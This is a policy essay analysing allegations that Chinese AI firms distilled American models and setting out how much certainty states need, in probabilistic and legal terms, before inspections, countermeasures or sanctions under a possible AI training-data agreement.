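One of these figures can be checked against an earlier letter to US lawmakers, described by Lawfare, in which Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, Alibaba's traffic averaged at least 2.2 million exchanges a day from 6 June to the end of July. That is consistent with the peak of nearly 3 million a day that Anthropic reported. Alternatively, Anthropic may later have attributed more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

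### From an account to a company

An accuser that counts exchanges still has to show who controlled the accounts. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists warning signs that US agencies recommend looking for, such as accounts that are active around the clock, new subscriptions that reach their usage limit immediately, and groups of accounts that behave alike. A large business customer, a team running benchmarks, or a reseller with thousands of unrelated customers could produce some of these patterns.

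The main difficulty in attributing accounts to a company is that Anthropic does not sell access in China, so Chinese users often buy it through proxy services that resell it. Anthropic found that some of the accounts it linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A group of accounts therefore does not identify one company the way an impurity can identify a stockpile of sarin.

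The content of the requests can be much better evidence. According to Anthropic, SenseTime, another of the seven, used Claude to write its distillation software and to start and monitor training runs, while Zhipu used it to score and filter training data. An ordinary customer would have no reason to do this, and these uses show what Claude's answers were for. However, Anthropic holds the records, so outsiders have to trust its account of them.

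Anthropic's evidence is weaker where it relies on inference about motive. Anthropic concluded that MiniMax had set up a proxy service to harvest exchanges, partly because the service hid its link to MiniMax and offered only American models. A company trying to profit from a forbidden but popular product might do both.

The only error rate in these accusations is for blocking requests, not for identifying the companies that sent them. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that Anthropic's filters against distillation may block legitimate requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases. The share of blocked requests that are legitimate also depends on how common distillers are. Even a perfect filter would not show which company had sent a request.

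An independent body could measure how often analysts name the wrong company by hiring testers to send traffic through the same resellers. Some testers would imitate a distiller, and others would behave like heavy but ordinary customers. The body would then ask Anthropic's analysts to identify them. The OPCW tests its laboratories in a similar way.

### From a company to a model

Evidence that a company queried a model does not prove that it trained on the answers. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and passed off the replies as coming from its Kimi model. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges and built software to prepare them for training, but some of the traffic only served customers. The number of exchanges is therefore an upper limit on the training material from those accounts.

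A developer can also train on a model's answers without holding an account. Anthropic says that SenseTime's training material included conversations with Claude that SenseTime had bought from data vendors, who had collected them from users of intermediary services. A later buyer might not know where the data came from. A rule against knowingly training on another company's outputs would then be hard to enforce, as it would be for the virus archive.

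American providers could strengthen this link, because they choose the answers that suspected accounts receive. US agencies already advise them to alter these answers subtly so that they are less useful for training. If a provider chose the alterations at random and deposited a sealed record of them, it could later test whether the suspect's next model reproduced them, as with a canary. Several of the accused companies publish their models, so a neutral laboratory could run the test without their permission.

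The newest allegation has the least public evidence behind it. In October 2026 the news site The Information, citing anonymous sources, reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) notes that nobody had independently published server logs, account records or training data to support this, and that similar outputs would not prove the claim. On 30 September OpenAI had announced that it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users, and attributed a core group to people linked to Moonshot. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation.

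### The American government's accusation

On 8 September 2026, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, the US government's NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models, and listed the models involved for each company. The agencies said this had happened "likely with Chinese government awareness".

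US intelligence standards define "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80%. If the agencies used the word in that sense, they left at least a 20% chance that Beijing did not know. Beijing could also have known about the campaigns without directing them, since a government may see no reason to stop its companies from breaking a foreign firm's terms of service. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the advisory presents no direct evidence that the Chinese state directed or coordinated the campaigns.

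Some details in the advisory cannot be right as written. According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, the model on which R1 was built. Three of the twelve, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, and most of the others appeared after R1's release in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, and a wrong date doesn't make the whole accusation false. But a tribunal that found an error like this in one list would want to see the records behind the advisory's other lists.

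The agencies' description of the scale is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's. They wrote of "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" with all the American companies since late 2024, while Anthropic's counts for the five developers total about 190 million exchanges with Claude alone within five months. The agencies may have used older data or deliberately cautious language, but a reader cannot tell which.

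### Replies from China

The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times responded to Anthropic's letter about Alibaba in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who attributed the accusation to "technological hegemony anxiety" and said that the whole industry uses distillation. That is true, but it does not answer the charge that Alibaba used thousands of fraudulent accounts. Tian also had a connection to the dispute, since Anthropic accused SenseTime three months later. Alibaba had not replied to the newspaper by publication.

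The accusers also have their own interests. Anthropic competes with these companies and has asked American policymakers to act against them. Fortune (2026) noted alongside Anthropic's complaint that the company had agreed in September 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement suggests that a government proposing a treaty on training data would face awkward questions about its own companies, though it is not evidence about what Alibaba did.

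### What governments did

The White House accused China publicly on 23 April 2026, more than four months before the agencies published their detailed case. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'* quotes a memorandum in which Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, alleged that the campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts. The administration planned to share intelligence with American companies and develop best practices for defence, according to New Kerala's *US Flags Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* (2026). The State Department then sent a cable naming DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, as TechRadar's *'Extraction and distillation'* reports.

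Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that any of this would frighten Chinese laboratories. If Anthropic's attribution is right, his doubt was reasonable, because the Alibaba campaign described in its letter began the day before the memorandum and continued for six weeks after it.

The September advisory went further, recommending that providers secretly give suspected distillers worse answers or switch them to weaker models. These measures need less certainty than a sanction because a provider can easily reverse them. But an innocent customer cannot contest them if she does not know she is under suspicion. SecureWorld warns that behavioural signs can implicate innocent users and miss real distillers, and that honest heavy users may now wonder whether they are getting worse answers.

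In November the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips rented in overseas data centres. AsiaOne links the restrictions to the spying allegations around Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, not to distillation. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China threatened countermeasures.

The US government made its accusations without a neutral finding, and no international body is responsible for producing one. CNN Chile reports that the government's own testing centre examined one of the disputed models, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, and rated it the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber operations. The evaluation measured the model's abilities but did not address Anthropic's claim that Zhipu had obtained some of them from American models.

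## How certain states should be before each kind of response

The White House accused China publicly, and American agencies advised companies to give suspected distillers worse answers, but neither explained how certain it had to be first. A government can decide how certain to be before each response by comparing two possible mistakes, responding to a state that kept the agreement and leaving a real violation unanswered.

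### Comparing the two mistakes

Let *p* be the probability of a violation, L1 the loss from acting against a compliant state, and L2 the loss from leaving a violation unanswered. If governments respond, they suffer L1 only when the accused state is innocent, so their expected loss is (1 − *p*) × L1. If they do nothing, their expected loss is *p* × L2. Responding is the better choice when:

*p* > L1 ÷ (L1 + L2)

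How certain a state should be before responding depends only on the ratio between two losses, the loss from acting against a state that has complied and the loss from failing to act against one that has not. If the first loss is nine times the second, the threshold is 90%. If it is a quarter of the second, the threshold is 20%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) sets out the same rule for trials, where two equally bad mistakes give a threshold of 50%.

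L2 is easy to overstate because it covers only the harm that the response would prevent. Suppose a developer has trained a model on the virus archive and published it. Sanctions cannot recall the copies, so L2 includes only the later violations that sanctions would deter. If L1 is 90 and leaving out the harm from the copies lowers L2 from 10 to 5, the threshold rises from 90% to about 95%. A terrible violation therefore justifies acting on weaker evidence only if the response would prevent harm.

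Governments can usually choose between several responses, which changes the comparison. The losses in this table are invented.

| Response | Loss if the state complied | Loss if it violated the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 12 |
| Inspection | 2 | 4 |
| Sanctions | 20 | 2 |

Inspecting a compliant state causes a loss of 2, and inspecting a state that committed a violation prevents a loss of 8, so the threshold for inspection is 2 ÷ (2 + 8), or 20%. If sanctions were the only alternative to doing nothing, L1 would be 20 and L2 would be 10, so the threshold for sanctions would be 20 ÷ (20 + 10), or 67%. When inspection is also possible, that threshold rises to 18 ÷ (18 + 2), or 90%, because sanctions add 18 to the loss from inspection if the state complied and reduce it by only 2 if it did not. States that refuse to set up inspections must therefore either ignore fairly strong evidence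 or punish a rival on the basis of it.

### What one positive test is worth

Suppose that, before anyone tests a developer's model, governments put the chance that the developer trained on the archive at 5% (the prior probability). The test has a detection probability of 60% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and it comes out positive.

Out of 10,000 such cases, 500 would be violations, and the test would flag 300 of them. It would also flag 95 of the 9,500 compliant developers. The probability of a violation after a positive result is therefore 300 ÷ 395, or about 76%. In this example, that is enough for an inspection but too little for sanctions. A negative result would lower the probability from 5% to about 2%.

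A test with fewer false positives could justify sanctions. With the same prior and detection probability, 90% certainty of a violation requires a false-positive rate of about 0.35%, and 99% certainty requires about 0.03%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.35%, an accuser would have to test about 850 models known to be compliant and get no false positives. For 0.03%, it would have to test nearly 10,000. No one has that many comparable large models, so such low rates are realistic only for tests whose error rate follows from their design, such as tests that use the randomly drawn canaries Zhang and colleagues recommend.

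All three inputs are illustrative. The 5% is the least supported, because there is no record of past violations to estimate it from. The 60% is optimistic for a document that a developer used only once. The basic comparison on OLMo 2 detected 3.8% of such documents at a 1% false-positive rate. At that detection rate, a positive result would raise the probability from 5% to only about 17%, which is too low even for an inspection.

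The 1% figure could also be wrong. *Needles in the Haystack*, a 2009 genetics study, examined a method for deciding whether a person's DNA is present in a pooled sample. If the comparison samples differ even slightly from what the method assumes, it is "exceedingly likely" to wrongly conclude that a person's DNA is present. The risk is greater still for relatives of someone whose DNA really is in the pool. A developer that lawfully trained on published virology is in much the same position as those relatives.

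A second positive result counts as much as the first only if the errors of the two tests are independent. Each positive multiplies the odds of a violation by 60, so two independent positives would raise the probability to 99.5%. Courts have made serious mistakes by assuming independence. In 1964 a California couple, the Collinses, were accused of a robbery because they matched the robbers' description. A mathematician multiplied the frequencies of features such as a beard and a moustache, as if they were unrelated, and got odds of 1 in 12 million. The jury convicted, and California's Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968. In Britain, Sally Clark's conviction for murdering her two infant sons relied partly on a figure of 1 in 73 million for two natural cot deaths. The witness had squared the chance of one such death, although brothers share genes and a home. Two membership tests on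 one model can likewise share a flaw, such as the effect of published virology, and a second positive then adds little.

### Testing many models, or one model many times

If *n* independent tests each have a false-positive rate *e*, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Inspectors who test 40 compliant models with a 1% false-positive rate therefore have a 33% chance of falsely accusing at least one developer. To lower that chance to 1%, they would need a false-positive rate of about 0.025% per test.

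Analysts can run many tests without noticing. *Hidden multiple comparisons increase forensic error rates* (Vanderplas, Carriquiry and Hofmann, 2024) covers examiners who try to match a cut wire to the tool that cut it. An examiner slides the wire along a test cut made by the blade until the marks line up. In a simple case this amounts to at least 15 comparisons, though she reports one conclusion. At the 2% error rate pooled from studies of similar marks, 15 comparisons give a 26% chance of a false match. The paper also includes the case of Brandon Mayfield, an American whom the FBI wrongly linked to the 2004 Madrid train bombings through a fingerprint. The mistake was partly due to the size of the database, since a larger one is more likely to contain a very similar print from an innocent person.

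Statisticians disagree about how a search affects the evidence against the person it finds. In 2008 a search of 338,000 DNA profiles identified John Puckett as a suspect in a 1972 killing. The prosecution's expert said his profile occurred in about 1 in 1.1 million men of his ethnic group. The defence's expert multiplied that figure by the size of the database, as recommended in a 1996 report by the US National Research Council, and got about one in three. Critics of this method reply that the question is whether Puckett left the traces, and testing other people does not make him more likely to match by chance. They add that the search strengthens the case against him, because it excludes everyone else in the database.

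The critics' last point does not apply to a treaty, because although someone certainly left the DNA, perhaps no developer trained on the archive. Clearing 39 models therefore does not incriminate the fortieth. Their main point does apply. If each of 40 developers has a 5% chance of being a violator and one test flags a model, the probability that its developer is a violator is about 76%, however many others the inspectors tested. A broad search usually starts from a lower prior, because the inspectors have no particular reason to suspect any one developer. If the prior is 0.5%, a positive result raises the probability to only about 23%.

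Testing one model in 40 different ways makes a positive result much weaker evidence. If the tests are independent and the accuser counts any positive result as a failure, an innocent developer has a 33% chance of failing. Even if every violator failed, a failure would only triple the odds of a violation, raising a 5% prior probability to about 14%. An accuser who reported only the positive test could claim a probability of 76%. Vanderplas and her colleagues want examiners to report how many database entries they searched and how many results they examined, and a state that publishes an accusation should do the same for its tests.

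### Errors in handling

The false-positive rate of a canary test covers only chance. It excludes errors such as a laboratory testing the wrong model, the canary leaking onto a public website, or someone swapping the list of unused strings. Suppose such errors would produce a positive result for 1% of compliant developers. If the accuser then reports a one-in-a-million chance of a false positive, the result is no stronger as evidence than one with a 1% false-positive rate, because the true rate is the sum of the two.

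With the 5% prior and a 60% detection probability, an error rate of one in a million would make a violation 99.997% probable. A 1% rate of handling errors reduces that to 76%. Adding canaries would make no difference, so the accuser should spend its money on reducing handling errors. Blind samples, a second laboratory and a trial run on a model older than the canaries would each catch some of them. The 1% is also invented, but states could agree to measure the rate by sending laboratories models whose history the organisers know, much as the OPCW tests its chemists.

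### A ladder of responses

The next table lists six responses, from mildest to most severe, each with an illustrative ratio of losses and the threshold that follows from it. Each ratio compares the response with the next milder one. The last column gives the standard that an existing body applies to a comparable step.

| Response | L1 : L2 | Threshold | Existing practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private query | 1 : 24 | 4% | IAEA inspectors query an operator after an alarm, with a false-alarm probability fixed beforehand and no standard for the probability of a violation |
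| Consultation | 1 : 9 | 10% | Under the 1974 nuclear test treaty, either side could ask about even a slight apparent breach |
| Inspection | 1 : 4 | 20% | The OPCW must carry out a challenge inspection unless three-quarters of its Council call the request frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty |
| Public finding | 4 : 1 | 80% | "Reasonable grounds to believe" for the OPCW's investigators, but "fully conclusive" evidence for the ICJ's gravest findings |
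| Countermeasures | 6 : 1 | 86% | In general law, the breach must really have occurred; in the WTO, members must first adopt a finding |
| Sanctions | 9 : 1 | 90% | The UN Security Council has no stated standard |

The order of the thresholds is easier to defend than their exact values. A private query takes an innocent developer a few days' work to answer, while sanctions may deprive it of years of business and provoke retaliation against the accuser.

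In existing practice, the required certainty does not rise with the severity of the response as it does in the table. The Security Council can impose the heaviest measures without stating how certain it is, whereas the ICJ requires its strictest proof before ordering a state to prosecute suspects and pay compensation. A court's strictness is partly justified because its findings are permanent and other governments may use them to support measures the judges never considered. Because other states' responses can add to the harm from a false finding, the table sets the threshold for a public finding close to that for countermeasures, even though a finding by itself only damages a reputation.

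In this example, the 76% probability from one positive test justifies an inspection. Suppose inspectors would find suspicious traces, such as deleted download logs, at 80% of developers that had used the archive and 5% of those that had not. Finding them would raise the probability to about 98%, above every threshold in the table. A clean inspection would lower it only to about 40%, because one violator in five would have hidden the traces. States would still have good reason to look further, but not to punish. They should agree beforehand on what a clean inspection proves, since the accused will present it as an acquittal.

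### Countermeasures at the state's own risk

A countermeasure is a normally unlawful act that a state takes in response to another state's breach, to make it stop or make amends. For instance, if one state breaks an AI agreement, its rival might suspend its own duty under the agreement to share safety data. Retorsion is an unfriendly but lawful act, such as cutting off aid or refusing to sell chips when the state never promised otherwise. International law requires no proof of wrongdoing for retorsion.

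The main rules on countermeasures are in the *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), which the UN's International Law Commission prepared and tribunals often treat as a statement of customary law. They set no standard of proof for a state that takes countermeasures. According to the accompanying UN commentary, a state that relies on its own assessment "does so at its own risk" and may itself be responsible for a wrongful act if the assessment is mistaken. Honest belief is no defence, whether the state was 95% sure or guessed.

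The commentary explains an older arbitration that seemed more lenient. In 1978 a tribunal considering American measures against French airlines, in a dispute over an air services agreement, remarked that each state "establishes for itself its legal situation". But the tribunal found that the United States was responding to a French breach, and it did not decide that an unjustified belief in a breach would have been enough.

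A state that acts first may also have trouble proving the breach later. Mexico taxed soft drinks made with sweeteners other than cane sugar, and defended the tax as a countermeasure against American breaches of the North American trade agreement. Corn Products International challenged the tax before an arbitral tribunal, which rejected the defence in 2008. Mexico had to establish an earlier American breach, but the United States was not a party to the case, so the tribunal had no power to decide whether the United States had breached the agreement. A state that suspends its duties because of a canary test could lose in the same way if no court or panel can rule on the test.

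The rules also limit the damage a mistake can do. A state must first call on the other to comply. It must then give notice of the countermeasure and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights without doing so. Its measures must be reversible as far as possible, and it must stop once the other state has ended the breach and made amends. It may not use force or violate fundamental human rights, and its response must be proportionate. In 1997 the ICJ found that Hungary was in breach for abandoning a joint dam project on the Danube with Czechoslovakia. It still held that Czechoslovakia had acted unlawfully by diverting much of the river in response, because the diversion was disproportionate.

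A response that can be reversed has a lower L1, and so a lower threshold. Withholding safety data for three months does an innocent rival much less harm than publishing its trade secrets. The own-risk rule raises the threshold, because the compensation a state may owe adds to its expected loss. The rule will deter careless accusers only if a tribunal can hear the case. Neither the United States nor China accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction, so an AI agreement would need its own tribunal for the rule to have much effect between them.

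Eichensehr explains in *Cyberattack Attribution as Empowerment and Constraint* that countermeasures are lawful only against the state responsible for the breach. If governments are 90% sure that a developer used the archive, and 80% sure that its state would be responsible for that use, they should be 72% sure that the state broke the agreement. An agreement that makes each state answerable for every developer on its territory would remove most of the doubt about the state's responsibility.

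It is less clear which states may respond. Training on dangerous virus data may threaten every state without injuring any one in particular, and the 2001 articles leave open whether uninjured states may take countermeasures. According to the book chapter *Third-party countermeasures*, the most common criticism of such countermeasures is that they invite abuse and favour powerful states. The chapter cites Britain's 1850 blockade of the Greek port of Piraeus over a private individual's claims. An agreement could reduce this risk by allowing joint countermeasures only after a vote or a panel's finding.

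The law also does not oblige a government to publish its evidence. The UK government holds that a state which publicly blames another for a cyber operation has no general duty to disclose the information behind its decision. A government may have good reasons to protect its sources, but other states cannot calculate the probability of a violation from an undisclosed test, so they have no strong reason to join the response.

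### Should judges use numbers at all?

Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2019) describe courts' "exceeding reluctance" to explain what reasonable doubt means, let alone to give it a percentage. In 1988 an American appeals court held that jurors already understand the phrase and that defining it only makes it less clear. This reluctance reflects a reasonable worry that a figure such as 76% looks more exact than the guesses that produced it. Laurence Tribe also feared that jurors given a formula would treat judging as a mechanical task.

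Analysts can best address the worry about false exactness by reporting a range. If the prior could be anywhere between 2% and 10%, the positive test in the example gives a probability between 55% and 87%. Every value in that range is high enough for an inspection and too low for sanctions, so nobody has to defend a single figure of 76%. Tribe's worry applies less to treaty bodies, whose members are diplomats and specialists with time to question an analyst. States have also accepted numbers in test design, such as the IAEA's false-alarm probabilities. They could use numbers to design the test and decide on an inspection, and still let a tribunal describe its final conviction in words.

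Treaty bodies already demand different proof for different steps, although one objection is that the same standard should apply to everybody. Criminal courts, as Ross points out in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, use the same standard for war crimes as for petty theft. A threshold that moves with the stakes could also let a government describe the stakes in whatever way suits its evidence, so the threshold for each type of response should be set before any dispute begins. James Green, who criticises the ICJ's shifting wording on self-defence, proposes something similar for military force. He accepts that standards should vary between kinds of dispute, but wants an explicit and constant one for deciding whether an armed attack occurred. States decide for themselves at first whether to fight back, and they need to know what evidence they will later have to produce. States that take countermeasures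 need to know this too.

If governments impose sanctions only when a violation is at least 90% likely, and they judge the probabilities correctly, then on average at most one sanctioned state in ten will be innocent. The share will be lower if most cases are well above the threshold. At a probability of 99%, for example, about one sanctioned state in a hundred will be innocent. If governments habitually overestimate the probability, the share can exceed one in ten despite the threshold.

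### Will rivals agree on the losses and the prior?

The United States and China would probably disagree about the harm from a violation, the harm from a false accusation, and each other's likelihood of cheating, but they do not need to agree exactly to support the same response. If a test detects 60% of violations and has a 1% false-positive rate, a positive result justifies an inspection when the prior probability of a violation is above about 0.4%, and sanctions only when it is above about 13%. Governments that put the prior at 1% and 12% would disagree strongly about the accused, yet both should support an inspection and oppose sanctions.

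The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this method with a 1983 paternity case in Minnesota, in which an expert testified in effect that an unrelated man had a 1 in 1,121 chance of matching the child's genes. On a simplified calculation, the probability of paternity exceeds 90% for any prior probability above about 0.8%. The encyclopedia argues that the mother's testimony and other evidence put the prior above that level, whatever its exact value. The method fails when the plausible priors fall on both sides of the threshold, and the right response is then to gather more evidence.

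The losses are somewhat easier to settle, because only their ratio matters and states can negotiate it before they know who will be the accuser. States that expect to be accused will want a higher threshold for sanctions than states that expect to accuse, but most large AI powers should expect to be in both positions.

The prior can also be unfair. Suppose governments assign a 20% prior to developers in one country and 5% to those in another. The same positive test gives 94% in the first country and 76% in the second, so the first state faces sanctions and the second an inspection. A compliant developer in the distrusted country would bear a higher risk of wrongful punishment because of what other developers there did. *Honing Cyber Attribution* suggests narrowing the suspects by objective indicators of which states have the capacity and incentive to attack, to reduce false accusations. Capacity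 is a fairly neutral criterion, but rivals readily attribute incentive to each other. An agreement could start every developer at the same prior and adjust it only for the developer's own conduct, such as buying the archive from a broker. This would treat developers equally but ignore some true information.

Another proposal is to leave out the prior and set a threshold for the likelihood ratio. In the example, the ratio is 60% ÷ 1%, or 60. DNA laboratories often report a match only if the ratio exceeds a fixed value such as 1,000 or 1,000,000, according to *A Fast-Fourier-Transform-Based Dynamic Likelihood Ratio Framework for Controlling False Positives* (2026). Critics say these values are arbitrary and waste useful evidence. A fixed threshold also depends on an unstated assumption about the prior. A ratio of 1,000 raises a 5% prior to 98%, but it raises a prior of one in a thousand to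 only 50%. States can use a fixed ratio to decide which evidence to consider, but not to decide how to respond.

### The blue bus and the accused developer

Even states that accept the arithmetic may think it the wrong basis for blame. In a hypothetical that Tribe published in 1971, a bus hits Mrs Brown, who is colour-blind and cannot describe it. The Blue Bus company owns 80% of the buses in town, so there is an 80% chance that a blue bus hit her. That is well above the 50% threshold in a civil suit, yet most people think she should not win on that figure alone. In a more extreme version, 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard kill a guard and one takes no part. Any prisoner picked at random is 99% likely to be guilty, but few people would convict him. In both cases, the statistics describe a group and include nothing about what the defendant did.

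Philosophers and lawyers have offered several explanations:

- The evidence is incomplete. Mrs Brown could have asked for the drivers' schedules, and a court should be suspicious if she did not.
- The verdict would not reward good behaviour. If the Blue Bus company pays because of its market share, careful driving does not protect it.
- The evidence would be the same whether or not the defendant did it, so it should carry no weight.
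- The intuition is a bias. Eyewitnesses are often unreliable, and courts that prefer them to sound statistics will make more mistakes.

Each explanation has critics. No one could have collected better evidence in the prison yard, for example, and some scholars calculate that group statistics do favour guilt under plausible assumptions. But all except the last have the same implications for AI training.

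An accusation resembles the blue-bus case if it relies on the fact that most developers in a country have used the archive. States that accepted this argument would also blame a developer that had carefully filtered its data, so it would have no reason to filter. The result of a canary test depends instead on the data used to train the particular model, so a developer that keeps the canary out of its data will pass, apart from errors that occur at a known rate. The test is still statistical, but so is DNA evidence, and some American appeals courts have allowed convictions based solely on a DNA match from a database search.

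Most accusations will combine evidence from a developer's own model with background evidence such as its country's reputation, and governments should check how much each contributes. Suppose they assign a developer an 80% prior probability of violation because of its country's reputation, and a weak test multiplies the odds by 2.25. The probability of a violation is then 90%. A 5% prior and a test that multiplies the odds by 171 also give 90%. In the first case the accusation rests mainly on reputation, and the developer could have done little to avoid it. In the second it rests mainly on evidence from the developer's own model. An action threshold based only on the final probability treats both cases the same, so the agreement has to distinguish them in another way.

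A treaty could require, before sanctions, at least one piece of evidence about the developer's conduct other than the test, such as download logs, a purchase record, or an employee's testimony. An inspection gives governments a fair chance to find such evidence. The requirement would also guard against handling errors, since a mislabelled sample does not create a matching purchase record. However, a developer could escape sanctions by destroying its records. States could address this by making record-keeping a duty, so that missing records would be a separate, easily proved breach with a milder penalty.

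### What an agreement could fix in advance

None of the losses, priors or thresholds in these examples comes from a treaty or a measurement. The formulas hold for any figures that states choose to put into them. States could settle the following matters before anyone has an accusation to make:

- **The error budget.** If the parties test 40 models a year and accept one false positive per decade on average, each test needs a false-positive rate of 0.25%. With a 5% prior and a 60% detection probability, a positive result then gives about 93%. The budget has to include handling errors as well as chance.
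- **The counting rules.** In a study of handwriting examiners, the reported false-positive rate was 3.1%. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, showed that it rises to 3.6% if inconclusive answers no longer count as correct. An agreement should say how to treat a test that gives no clear answer, or laboratories can improve their record by declining the hard cases.
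- **The scope of the threshold.** The agreement has to state whether a threshold applies separately to the developer's use of the archive and to the state's responsibility, or to the whole accusation. Only the second option matches the derivation of the threshold, because the loss from punishing an innocent state depends on the whole accusation being true.
- **The register.** The neutral body that holds the sealed canary lists could also record every test, including the negative ones.
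- **The ladder.** For each response, the parties could fix a threshold, the range of priors to use, and any further evidence they require.
- **Repair.** If later evidence clears the accused state, the others could owe it a public correction, an immediate end to the measures and compensation. The parties could also agree on a time limit, after which sanctions lapse unless a new vote renews them.
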